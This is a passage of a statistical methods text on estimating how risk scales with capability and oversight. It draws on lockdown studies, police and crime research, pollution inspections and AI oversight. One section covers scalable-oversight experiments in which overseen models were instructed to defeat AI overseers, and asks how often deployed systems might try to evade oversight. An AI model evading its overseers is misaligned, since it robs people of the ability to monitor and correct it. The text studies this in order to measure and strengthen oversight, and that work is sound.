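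*The coronavirus response* quotes researchers' estimates that the restrictions had prevented 3.1 million deaths and that lockdown alone had cut transmission by 81 per cent, with an interval from 75 to 87 per cent. It also quotes their warning that the individual effects of the other restrictions were "not identifiable" because the restrictions had followed one another so closely.

The same warning applies to estimates of lockdown's effect. Effects on transmission multiply, so if two restrictions begin within days of each other, later deaths mainly reflect their combined effect. A total cut of 81 per cent could come from lockdown alone, or from two restrictions that each cut transmission by 56 per cent. The few days between the restrictions could in principle distinguish these cases, but the time from infection to death varies by weeks, which makes such a short gap hard to detect.

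Swedish researchers reran the original code and published their objections in *Nature* that December. The model gave the last restriction in each country an extra, country-specific effect. In ten countries the last restriction was usually lockdown, but Sweden had no lockdown, and its last restriction was a ban on public events. The model estimated that this ban cut transmission by 71 per cent in Sweden, but that the same kind of ban cut it by less than 2 per cent in the other ten countries. When the researchers changed which restriction counted as Sweden's last, the large effect moved to that restriction. They concluded that the model tended to attribute almost the entire decline to whichever restriction came last.

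According to *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, the data before lockdown did not fully determine the model's estimates, so the result also depended on its prior, which favoured a few large changes over several small ones. With a looser prior, the same model indicated that fatal infections in the UK were already falling before full lockdown. Another group applied the Imperial team's model for US states to Europe and estimated that lockdown had little or no effect, because transmission was usually already low when it began.

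These objections don't show that lockdowns were ineffective. The estimate of the restrictions' combined effect is more secure than the estimates of how much each one contributed. *A comparative analysis of the effects of containment policies* reports that the restrictions together were enough to bring the reproduction number below 1. That conclusion still assumes that people would not have reduced their contacts on their own initiative. The narrow interval for lockdown was misleading because it was valid only if the model's assumptions were correct. The intervals narrowed further as more deaths entered the data, although the order and spacing of the restrictions had not changed.

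### Why oversight grows with capability

Organizations usually pay for capability and oversight from the same budget, and both benefit from the same tools. The link is even closer if AI systems do the research. Li and colleagues describe a race in which AI systems provide all the research labor, and a fixed share θ of it goes to oversight. Leaving out constants, and using C and O for their two quantities, the equations are

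dC/dt ∝ C^(1−β) × [(1 − θ)C]^λ

dO/dt ∝ O^(1−β_O) × [θC]^(λ_O)

λ measures how strongly extra labor speeds up capability research, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. λ_O and β_O are the corresponding exponents for oversight research. The feedback exponent for capability is p = 1 + λ − β.

C appears in both equations, which ties oversight to capability. Dividing the second equation by the first shows that, when p is 1 or more, oversight eventually follows a power of capability, O ∝ C^s, with

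s = (λ_O − (p − 1)) / β_O

Risk is then proportional to C^(α − γs), so the data again determine only α − γs, not α and γ separately. The p of 1.39 in Li and colleagues' examples comes from estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. If λ_O and β_O are both 1, s is 0.61, so oversight grows by about half with each doubling of capability, much as in the example above. Neither capability nor oversight grows exponentially in this case, so a ridge doesn't require constant growth rates.

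The exponent s also determines whether oversight keeps up with capability. The ratio of oversight to capability falls toward zero if s is below 1 and rises without limit if s is above 1. If λ_O is below p − 1, the formula for s no longer applies, because oversight levels off while capability goes to infinity. The share of research labor devoted to oversight, θ, doesn't appear in the formula. With the values above, raising θ from 10 to 20 per cent gives about 2.4 times as much oversight at the same capability, but the ratio still falls toward zero. The share determines the long-run ratio only when s is exactly 1. Li and colleagues caution that safety spending is still useful because it can provide more time.

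The ridge can remain even when the share of labor given to oversight rises with capability. In one of the paper's examples, the share left for capability research falls as the inverse square root of capability, so nearly all labor eventually goes to oversight. Capability then grows exponentially and has no critical time. But the paper assumes that oversight research is difficult, so oversight grows only as the square root of capability. The logarithms of capability and oversight still end up on a straight line, with a slope of 0.5.

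The race model is theoretical, and Li and colleagues did not fit it to data. They suggest measuring how much money oversight research receives, how it responds to labor, and how quickly it becomes harder. Incidents may also prompt more oversight, which further complicates estimation.

### Insurgents and armies

Military conflicts offer a case in which both sides adapt and researchers measure only the result. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, studied the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in a given province of Afghanistan or Iraq. They fitted the intervals between these days with

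τ_n = τ₁ n^(−b)

where τ₁ is the first interval and τ_n the nth. If the first interval is 100 days and b is 0.5, the 25th is 20 days. The frequency of fatal days is proportional to n^b, so the escalation exponent b is a feedback exponent for the cumulative number of fatal days. At b = 1, that number would grow exponentially.

The estimates of b were scattered around 0.5. Johnson and colleagues explain this with the insurgents' lead over the army, which they assume sets the frequency of fatal days. If the lead rises or falls by one step at random after each fatal day, its typical size after n fatal days is √n, which gives a b of 0.5. If the army never adapts, the lead grows at every step and b is 1, while b is near 0 if the army cancels every gain. In Iraq, the intervals between fatal days began to lengthen around the time of the US troop surge, and b became negative.

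The exponent therefore describes the net result of adaptation by both sides. If insurgents and army both took steps twice as large, the lead would typically be twice as large, but b would still be 0.5. The version published in *Science*, as quoted in the skeptical blog post *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my*, states that the theory "does not require knowledge of specific adaptation or counteradaptation mechanisms". This makes forecasting easier, but it also means that b can't show whether better armor or fewer patrols would save more lives.

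Johnson and colleagues also found that provinces with a longer first interval escalated faster. In Afghanistan, b was close to 0.91 log₁₀ τ₁ − 1.25, and they used this formula to forecast when fatal days would occur, years ahead, from the first interval alone. The forecasts were at least the right order of magnitude, but later fatal days tended to come more slowly than predicted, which they took as a sign that the army was improving.

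Part of this relation may come from the fitting method. τ₁ and b are the intercept and slope of the same fitted line, so noise that raises one also tends to raise the other. The formula implies that all the provinces' lines pass close to a single point, near the 13th fatal day, where the interval is about 24 days. Lines that differ only through noise would also cross near the middle of the data. About half of the provinces had too few fatal days to analyze, so the estimates leave out the places where the army was most successful.

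Adaptation can also change the harm from each attack without changing when attacks occur. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) applies the same method to drone strikes, in which the stronger side attacks. The targets had no air defenses and could do little to prevent strikes, but they seem to have used vehicles less after strikes on vehicles peaked in 2011. An exponent fitted to the intervals between strikes would not reflect this response.

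### Ratios and gaps

The insurgents' lead is a difference between two sides, whereas the model R = A C^α / O^γ uses a ratio. Writers on AI risk often use differences too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a capability-control gap as the capability of AI systems minus society's capacity to control them. The paper stresses that this formula is only conceptual shorthand unless both quantities have a common scale.

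The ratio model works with any unit of oversight. If we count individual inspectors instead of teams of ten, every value of O becomes ten times as large, A changes to compensate, and α, γ and the forecasts stay the same. In a gap model, the same change of units can reverse the conclusion. The table uses the invented capability data and oversight that grows by 50% each year.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
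|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Oversight in teams | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Gap, oversight in teams | 0 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| Gap, oversight in inspectors | −9 | −13 | −18.5 | −25.8 | −34.6 |
| Gap, both scaled from 0 to 1 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.12 | 0 |

Capability moves further ahead of oversight if we count teams, but further behind if we count inspectors. Rescaling both series to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, as Sienicki and Sienicki also note. It makes the gap zero in the first and last years, however much faster capability grew.

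A gap is meaningful when both quantities have the same unit. If AI agents take 1,200 actions a day that need human review and staff can review 1,000, then 200 go unreviewed. But the size of the gap isn't a probability of disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a growing gap may still leave an adequate safety margin, while a constant one may already be dangerous. They would assess each kind of failure separately, because in a single score, improvements in one area can hide a serious weakness in another.

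A gap model does not avoid the ridge in practice, even though it has no separate exponents for capability and oversight. If the two are not measured on a common scale, the model needs a conversion factor w, the amount of capability that one unit of oversight offsets. Risk is proportional to a power of C − wO. Steady growth can identify w in principle, because the logarithm of C − wO follows a curve instead of a straight line, but the curve is too slight to measure. For the invented data with steady oversight, a gap model with w = 0.5 and an exponent of 1.3 has a log-likelihood only about 0.2 below that of the ratio models. In that gap model, doubling oversight in year five would prevent about 24 per cent of incidents. In the ratio models, it would prevent none if γ is 0, half if γ is 1 and three-quarters if γ is 2.

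## When oversight responds to incidents, and which data can separate the two effects

Oversight often grows because something has gone wrong. For example, a city hires police during a crime wave, or a regulator sends inspectors to the factories with the worst records. Higher risk then increases oversight while oversight reduces risk, and an ordinary regression mixes the two effects. Economists call the resulting error simultaneity bias. Unlike joint growth, which leaves α and γ undetermined, simultaneity can produce precise but wrong estimates of them.

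### The size of the bias

Suppose that each one per cent rise in risk leads officials to increase oversight by δ per cent. Leaving out constants, the two relations are

log R = α log C − γ log O

log O = δ log R

Replacing log O in the first equation with δ log R and collecting the terms in log R gives

log R = [α / (1 + γδ)] log C

A regression of log R on log C therefore returns α/(1 + γδ) instead of α. If α is 2 and γ is 1, the observed exponent is 1.33 when δ is 0.5 and 1.00 when δ is 1. At a δ of 1, a risk that would quadruple with each doubling of capability under constant oversight appears to only double. As δ increases further, the observed exponent approaches 0. Similarly, if a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees all year, the room's temperature record shows no effect of the weather.

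The lower exponent gives correct forecasts as long as officials keep responding in the same way. Once they can't, for example because every inspector is already busy, the forecasts are too low, because each doubling of capability then multiplies the risk by 4 instead of 2 or 2.5.

In the invented data, the observed exponent is 1.51. If γ were 1 and δ were 0.5, α would be 2.27.

### How oversight can appear to raise risk

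Adding log O to the regression doesn't remove the bias, because risk and oversight also change for reasons outside the model. We can estimate γ from a budget surplus that pays for extra inspectors, because any change in risk that follows is an effect of oversight. A crime wave obscures γ, because it raises risk and officials respond with more oversight, so high risk and high oversight appear together in the data.

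For a given level of capability, the fitted slope of log R on log O is

(δU − γV) / (δ²U + V)

where U is the variance of the random changes in risk and V is the variance of the random changes in oversight. The correct slope is −γ. The fitted slope is positive whenever δU is larger than γV, and oversight then seems to cause harm. The table shows the exponents that the regression returns when α is really 2 and γ is really 1.

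| Typical random change in risk, compared with oversight | α at δ = 0.5 | γ at δ = 0.5 | α at δ = 1 | γ at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Equally large | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Twice as large | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

A γ of −0.5 would mean that doubling oversight raises risk by 41 per cent. More data would not correct this bias.

### Delays in the response

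Oversight usually responds late, since budgets and training take time. Suppose α is 2, γ is 1 and δ is 0.5, and officials respond to the previous year's risk. If capability doubles once and then stays the same, risk is 4 times its old level in the first year, 2 times in the second, 2.8 times in the third and 2.4 times in the fourth, before settling near 2.5 times. If γδ were above 1, these swings would grow each year. When capability grows steadily, the delay changes only the constant A, and the observed exponent is still α/(1 + γδ).

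A delay between incidents and the oversight response can help with estimation. If officials set this year's oversight before this year's incidents occur, those incidents can't have influenced it. A regression on capability and oversight then gives the right exponents, provided that random changes in risk last no longer than a year. When a crime wave lasts longer, as they often do, officials hire more police in response to last year's crime, which also predicts more crime this year, so the bias returns. It also returns if officials see a wave coming and hire in advance.

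### Police and crime

Cities hire more police when they have more crime, and for decades this made police appear to have no effect on crime or to increase it. Levitt (1997), in *Using Electoral Cycles in Police Hiring to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime*, cites a survey of 22 studies that compared cities, 18 of which showed either no relation or more crime where there were more police. Detroit had twice as many officers per person as Omaha and over four times as much violent crime. If the difference in policing had caused the difference in crime, these two cities would give a γ of about −2, meaning that doubling a police force would quadruple crime.

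Steven Levitt looked for changes in police numbers that crime had not caused, and found them in election years. In 59 large US cities from 1970 to 1992, the number of officers per person grew by about 2 per cent in years with an election for mayor or governor and not at all in other years. Economists call an outside influence like these elections an instrument. Dividing the instrument's effect on risk by its effect on oversight gives an estimate of γ. If elections raise police numbers by 2 per cent and lower crime by 1 per cent, γ is 0.5.

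This works only if elections affect crime solely through the police. Politicians might also increase welfare payments or stimulate the economy before an election, so Levitt controlled for unemployment and for spending on welfare and education. He found no election cycle in either kind of spending. A less reassuring check let the effect of elections on hiring differ by region, which gives many instruments that should all lead to the same γ. A standard test rejected this at the 1 per cent level, largely because of the smaller cities.

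The table gives the estimates as elasticities, the percentage change in crime for each one per cent rise in police numbers. An elasticity of −0.3 corresponds to a γ of 0.3. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Estimate | Violent crime | Property crime |
|---|---|---|
| Levitt, levels of crime and police | 0.28 (0.05) | 0.21 (0.05) |
| Levitt, yearly changes | −0.27 (0.06) | −0.23 (0.09) |
| Levitt, election timing | −1.39 (0.55) | −0.38 (0.83) |
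| 2002 correction, yearly changes | −0.12 (0.06) | −0.13 (0.04) |
| 2002 correction, election timing | −0.79 (0.61) | 0.00 (0.34) |
| 2018 study, yearly changes | −0.12 (0.04) | −0.06 (0.03) |
| 2018 study, allowing for measurement error | −0.34 (0.10) | −0.17 (0.06) |

The corrections come from the economist Justin McCrary, who returns to two of his earlier papers on police in *Are Big Cities More Dangerous?* (2019). The first, published in 2002, traced Levitt's main result to a programming error. Levitt meant to give the most weight to crimes whose rates vary least from year to year, but the program did the reverse. Murder, the most variable crime, had an estimated elasticity of −3.05 and dominated the average for violent crime. With the right weights, the elasticity for violent crime shrank to −0.79, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 0.4, which is consistent with police being very effective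 or having no effect.

The estimates are imprecise because elections explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in police growth. An instrument that explains a share s of the variation in oversight multiplies the standard error by roughly 1/√s, or about 7 when s is 2 per cent. In the corrected estimates for violent crime, the standard error rose tenfold, from 0.06 to 0.61. McCrary also collected the mayoral election dates again, and they differed substantially from Levitt's for 33 of the 59 cities, but the new dates didn't make the estimates more precise.

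In the second paper, published in 2018, Aaron Chalfin and McCrary argued that errors in counting police had caused much of the trouble. According to the FBI's figures, New York lost a quarter of its officers in 2003 and hired most of them back a year later. The city's internal records show no such drop, listing 36,700 officers in 2003 compared with the FBI's 28,614. Chalfin and McCrary compared the FBI's counts with a separate Census Bureau survey for 242 cities from 1960 to 2010. The two sources agreed almost perfectly on the size of each force but poorly on yearly changes, which most of these regressions use.

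Two independent counts allow a correction. With controls, a one per cent rise in the Census count was associated with a 0.058 per cent fall in violent crime and a rise of only 0.161 per cent in the FBI count. Dividing −0.058 by 0.161 gives an elasticity of −0.36 for violent crime. Swapping the two counts gives −0.34, and the combined estimate is also −0.34. For murder, the combined estimate is −0.67, with a standard error of 0.24.

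This method corrects for errors in the counts but not for simultaneity. Chalfin and McCrary used police numbers from the previous October, and their results barely changed when they controlled for the local economy, city budgets, demographics and the spread of crack cocaine. Those controls account for factors that affect both crime and hiring, but not for cities hiring because they expect more crime, which would put the true γ for violent crime above 0.34. Another study, which used federal hiring grants from 1990 to 2001 as an instrument, gave an elasticity of −0.99. Chalfin and McCrary's method gave −0.83 for the same years, so most of the gap between the two studies seems to come from the period rather than the method.

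Recorded crime may also depend on police numbers. After deep budget cuts, the police department of Sacramento, California, announced that it would stop responding to burglaries. Fewer victims would then report them, so recorded burglary could fall along with the number of police. This, too, would make γ look smaller than it is.

Even these estimates don't settle whether more oversight is worth its cost. In the model R = A C^α / O^γ, it is if γ is larger than the ratio of spending on oversight to the expected loss. Chalfin and McCrary put the annual cost of police at $341 per person and that of crime at $995, a ratio of 0.34. Weighting crimes by their cost, they estimate a γ of 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.81. The estimate of 0.47 favors hiring more police, but even with half a century of data from 242 cities, the interval includes values below 0.34, so the cities may already have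 had too many.

The same regressions contain an estimate of α, the effect of a city's population on its crime. Earlier estimates were implausibly small, implying that crime per person falls sharply as a city grows. McCrary attributes this to errors in yearly population figures, which are at least as large as those in police counts. In work still in progress, he corrects for these errors and finds that crime rises nearly in proportion to population. This is a short-run effect, so it doesn't directly contradict the exponent of 1.16 for serious crime found by comparing cities. That exponent could be too low as an estimate of α, since it corresponds to an α of 1.36 if γ is 0.34 and δ is 0.5.

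### Outside shocks and staggered rules

Terror alerts, like elections, are an outside shock to oversight. Marginal Revolution's *The Effect of Police on Crime* (2003) describes how the economists Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok compared days of high and ordinary alert in Washington, DC. Police worked extra shifts on high-alert days, and crime fell substantially. Because the alerts had nothing to do with local crime, the comparison avoids the simultaneity problem. But it also assumes that alerts don't keep potential victims or offenders at home. In Chalfin and McCrary's summary of the published results, the effect appeared in burglary and car theft but not in violent crime.

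When places adopt a rule at different times, analysts can compare early adopters with those that haven't yet adopted it. Suppose incidents rise from 100 to 120 in states that start requiring audits and from 100 to 150 in states that don't. The rule seems to have cut incidents by 20 per cent. If it also doubled the amount of auditing, γ is log(150/120) / log 2, or 0.32.

The key assumption is that incidents would have grown equally fast in both groups without the rule. Similar trends before adoption make this more believable but can't prove it. The assumption fails if states legislate in response to incidents. A state that acts after an unusually bad year will probably have fewer incidents the next year whatever the law does, so the law will look more effective than it is. If states act because they expect a lasting increase, the law will look less effective than it is. The rule must also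 leave reporting unchanged, which excludes laws that require companies to disclose data breaches.

States that adopted early make a poor comparison group for states that adopt late, because the effect of a rule may take years to build up. If incidents are still falling in the early states, a late adopter will seem to gain less from the rule than it does.

### Random inspections in Gujarat

Random assignment removes simultaneity because incidents can't influence which units get more oversight. It still requires that oversight of one unit doesn't affect the others, for instance by driving offenders into the next district. It also requires enough units to detect an effect. In the early 1970s, researchers in Kansas City varied the number of police on 15 patrol beats and found no statistically significant difference in crime, but with so few beats they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

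*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger trial with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The trial raised inspections to the legal minimum for a randomly chosen group of factories. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, each of these factories was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, which averages about three a year.

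Factories in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for a violation, but their compliance with pollution limits improved only slightly. Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those with emissions at least five times the limit, or to impose costly penalties.

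Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect to poor targeting. Left to itself, the regulator inspected half of the factories less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten inspections. In simulations with a model fitted to the trial, they found that inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on their model of how factories and the regulator behave, whereas the slight rise in compliance comes directly from the random comparison.

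Because the dirtiest factories receive the most inspections, a simple comparison of factories would also make inspections appear to cause pollution. The trial avoids that error, but it measures the γ of random inspections, which may be well below the γ of targeted ones. If a random inspection is a third as effective as a targeted one, doubling the number of inspections by adding random ones raises effective oversight by only a third. The fitted γ is then about 0.4 times the value for targeted inspections.

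A separate trial in Gujarat shows why the outcome needs independent measurement. 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programs, reports that auditors under the standard scheme systematically understated pollution, with readings clustered just below the legal limit. In such records, pollution would hardly vary with factory size or the number of inspections, so α and γ would both look close to 0. When researchers changed the auditors' incentives, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories cut their emissions.

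### From laboratory exponents to deployed AI systems

Experimenters can vary capability and oversight separately by pairing AI overseers with overseen models of different strengths. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, rating the models on Elo scales and fitting straight lines to the ratings. Where those lines hold, the odds that oversight fails are proportional to C^α / O^γ. Here C and O are the strengths of the overseen model and the overseer that underlie their ratings, and α and γ are the slopes of the corresponding lines.

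Such exponents may not hold outside the laboratory. Engels and colleagues found slopes that differed widely between settings, so there is no single pair to use elsewhere. Their model also has plateaus, where greater general ability no longer improves skill at a task and the exponents fall to 0. An extrapolation to much stronger systems could therefore be too high or too low.

A laboratory exponent also describes how the odds of failure in one attempt grow with capability, while the number of incidents depends on how many attempts occur. If failures are rare and α is 1 in the laboratory, but the number of attempts grows as C^0.5, incidents grow as C^1.5. In the experiments, the overseen model had instructions to defeat the overseer. Estimating how often deployed systems would try without such instructions, and how this changes with capability, requires separate evidence. Companies also strengthen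 oversight after incidents, so field data have the bias that the experiments removed.

Random assignment during deployment would provide a more direct estimate of γ, which would in turn determine α. A company could keep its usual review for all of its AI agents' work and add extra review to a randomly chosen half. If the two halves have n₁ and n₂ incidents and the second receives k times as much oversight, then

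γ = log(n₁/n₂) / log k

with a standard error of about √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) / log k, if incidents are independent. For example, 100 incidents under ordinary review and 71 under double review give a γ of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.22. With ten times the review and 32 incidents in the second half, γ is again 0.5, but the standard error is only 0.09. A large difference in oversight thus saves a great deal of data. Since extra review also uncovers more incidents, the company would need to count them through a later audit that treats both halves alike.

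### Records that a company or regulator would need

Few of the necessary records are technically difficult to keep, but they have to exist before anyone knows which incidents will matter.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| All incidents and near misses, with dates of occurrence and discovery | Measures risk and the delay in reporting |
| Units and periods without incidents | Prevents the bias from dropping zero counts |
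| Results of random checks at a constant rate | Shows what share of incidents ordinary oversight finds |
| Two independent measures of each system's capability | Corrects α for measurement error |
| Number of systems, users or actions | Separates risk per use from growth in use |
| Two independent counts of oversight, such as payroll and review logs | Corrects γ for measurement error |
| Which reviews staff targeted and which they chose at random | Allows a separate γ for each kind |
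| The date of and reason for every change in oversight, and when it took effect | Measures δ and identifies changes that incidents did not cause |

The reason for a change in oversight is easy to record at the time but hard to reconstruct later. If a company doubles its review staff because a training course happened to finish in March, an analyst can use the change to estimate γ. The same increase after a serious incident mostly provides information about δ. Payroll records alone can't distinguish the two cases.

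## Detecting a threshold: breaks in a trend and warning signs before a transition

A single exponent can describe a whole record only if the relation between capability and risk stays the same. A new law, a different way of counting incidents or a new ability can change that relation partway through. A change point in time is a date at which the slope or level of the relation changes, while a threshold in capability is a value of C at which the relation changes, whatever the date.

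A single growing series can't show whether a break came from a capability threshold or from something else that happened in the same year. In the invented data, capability reaches 8 in year four, so a dangerous ability that appears at 8 would leave the same record as a new reporting rule introduced that year. Comparing units that reach 8 in different years can separate the two explanations, because a reporting rule would affect all of them in the same year, while a threshold would affect each one when it reached 8.

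### The broken-line model

The usual model for a threshold is a line with a kink:

log R = log A + α log C + δ (log C − log C*)₊

The subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. The risk exponent is therefore α below the threshold C* and α + δ above it. Replacing log C with the date turns the formula into a change-point model. Adding a constant that applies only beyond the break lets the line jump there as well as change slope. *Advances in Kth nearest-neighbour clutter removal* (2023) gives a general form with any number of breaks and a link function, which connects the expected value to the lines. With a logarithm as the link, the model can use the Poisson likelihood.

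If C* is known, for instance because a law applies above a certain size, this is an ordinary regression. If it isn't, a computer can try many values of C*, fit the other parameters at each one and keep the value that fits best.

### Why the search invalidates the ordinary test

To test for a break, an analyst compares the best broken line with a straight one, using twice the gain in log-likelihood as the test statistic. For one extra parameter, the ordinary critical value is 3.84, which the statistic exceeds by chance alone in 5 per cent of cases.

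This value assumes that the analyst chose the position of the break before seeing the data. If there is no break, δ is 0 and C* disappears from the model, so no value of C* is more correct than any other. The search then picks the position that best fits the noise. Statisticians call this the Davies problem, after Robert Davies. According to *A Smoothed P-Value Test When There is a Nuisance Parameter* (2015), the statistic at any one fixed date follows the usual distribution in large samples, but the largest of many such statistics does not.

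A rough calculation suggests that searching the middle 70 per cent of the dates in a long series without a break would give a statistic above 3.84 about 40 per cent of the time.

The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated critical values that allow for the search. The table shows his 5 per cent values from *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (2003), which corrected tables he had published ten years earlier.

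| Dates searched | One parameter changes | Two parameters change |
|---|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 40% of the series | 7.47 | 10.34 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

The 3.79 in the first row differs from 3.84 only because Andrews obtained his values by simulation. With a search over the middle 70 per cent, an estimated change has to be 2.9 standard errors from zero instead of 2.0, so detecting a change of the same size takes more than twice as much data. The search has to leave out the ends of the series, where only a few observations lie on one side of the break, because the largest statistic would grow without limit as the search approached them.

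Davies proposed a correction that uses only the calculated statistics. If M is the largest statistic, in standard errors, the chance of a value at least that large in one direction is at most about

Φ(−M) + V e^(−M²/2) / √(8π)

where Φ(−M) is the ordinary probability and V is the total distance the statistic moves up and down as the candidate break passes along the series. If M is 2.2 and V is 3, the two-sided probability rises from 0.03 to 0.13. *Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III* (2016) applies this test to the Leavitt law, a power law that relates the brightness of certain pulsating stars to their period.

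Andrews's table covers parameters that jump at a date. There is no general table for kinks at an unknown level of some other variable, because the critical value depends on the data. Bruce Hansen proposed simulating it. The analyst fits a straight line and multiplies each residual by a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The products form an artificial dataset with no threshold and noise of about the right size. The analyst then searches this dataset for a threshold in the same way as the real one, records the statistic and repeats the process thousands of times. The share of simulated statistics above the real one is the corrected probability.

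In *Inference When a Nuisance Parameter Is Not Identified Under the Null Hypothesis*, Hansen (1996) applied the method to a threshold that another economist had reported in US economic growth and found that sampling variation could explain it.

Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, tested Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's 2010 claim that economic growth slows once government debt passes a certain share of national output. For the United States from 1792 to 2009, the best-fitting kink was at 43.8 per cent. Growth rose slightly with debt below that level and fell with debt above it. The test statistic was 5.66, above the usual 5 per cent critical value of 3.84, but 15 per cent of the simulations without a threshold gave a higher value.

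That does not show the threshold is absent. In further simulations, the test detected a kink of the estimated size only about 70 per cent of the time, so Hansen calls the result inconclusive. Even if the kink is real, its location is very uncertain, even with more than two centuries of data. The 90 per cent interval runs from 31 to 70 per cent of output, and 70 was the highest value the search allowed.

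### Thresholds in smooth curves

Corrected critical values protect against mistaking noise for a threshold, but not against mistaking a smooth curve for one. On linear axes, a power law with α above 1 curves upward everywhere, so a line with one upward kink always fits it better than a straight line does. The search therefore always finds a "threshold", even in data without noise.

The table shows broken lines fitted by least squares to the invented incident counts. The last row adds a sixth year with 570 incidents, the number the power law predicts.

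| Data up to year | Highest capability | Fitted threshold | Incidents per unit of capability, below | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 16.3 |
| 6 | 32 | 11.9 | 9.7 | 23.1 |

An analyst who repeated this fit every year would always find that risk had recently begun to rise more steeply. A real threshold would stay at the same capability level as new data arrived, but the fitted one moves because a power law has no characteristic scale. Doubling the range of capabilities stretches the curve without changing its shape, so the best-fitting kink stays at the same fraction of the range. For α = 2 and data spread evenly from zero upward, that fraction is exactly one half.

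The corrected test fails here because it compares the broken line only with a straight one. In a Poisson fit to the five years of invented data, the statistic is about 12.4, above every 5 per cent critical value for one parameter in Andrews's table. That justifies rejecting the straight line but doesn't establish a threshold, because the power law fits the same counts slightly better than the broken line, with two parameters instead of four.

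The broken line should therefore be compared with a smooth curve. If the relation is straight on log-log axes, that curve is the power law. If the relation bends on those axes too, as it would for a system whose α rises gradually from 1 toward 2, the curve could be a quadratic in log C. Both models should use the same likelihood, and the position of the break counts as a parameter. Neither model is a special case of the other, so the usual critical values don't apply. Instead, one can simulate many datasets from the fitted smooth curve, fit both models to each, and count how often the broken line fits better by at least as much as it did on the real data.

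Telling a kink from a smooth bend takes much more data than detecting that a trend bends at all. With evenly spread observations, a broken line with its kink in the middle reproduces 15/16 of the bend in a quadratic. Only the remaining 1/16 can distinguish the two, so about 16 times as many observations are needed. This helps explain why several accelerating curves described the speed-up of AI capability since 2024 nearly as well as separate straight lines did.

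Hansen's method for calculating a confidence interval for the threshold also works when the true curve has no kink. The interval then estimates where the broken line that best approximates the curve over the observed range bends, so a narrow interval is not evidence that a threshold exists.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A threshold can also come from how researchers score a test. The best-known example is a dispute in 2022 and 2023 about language models that are long out of date.

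*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and about 2 × 10²² training operations. Accuracy then rose sharply. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause, but PaLM, a later model with a similar design, scored above chance after training with roughly eight times as much computation. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, a risk exponent fitted to smaller models would give no warning of them.

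Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the scores had created most of the jumps. Suppose the loss per digit, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct digit, falls as a power of model size. If an answer has n digits and errors are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer is

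e^(−n × loss)

The table shows an invented example in which the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Model size, as a multiple of the smallest | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per digit | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability that one digit is correct | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Probability that all five digits are correct | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
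| Average number of wrong digits | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. With twenty-digit answers, the sharp rise would come at models 100 times as large, although the underlying skill is the same. Small tests make the rise look more sudden. On a test of 50 questions, the second model would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting every answer wrong and seeming to have no ability.

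Schaeffer and his colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly. When they kept the strict score but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as most likely. For the LaMDA models, whose answers were public, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used a continuous score.

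Wei and colleagues had already raised part of this objection. They noted that exact-match scores can hide gradual progress, and found that loss was falling on six tasks where accuracy was still flat. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because it doesn't account for why the intermediate steps of a solution suddenly become better than chance.

Whether a strict score misleads also depends on its use. If an attack works only when all its steps succeed, the harm follows the strict score, and the sharp rise in harm is real. The gradual score is still better for forecasting. If the power law holds, the first two models' losses per digit in the table are enough to predict the third model's 14 per cent, while their exact-match results on a test of ordinary size would be almost no help.

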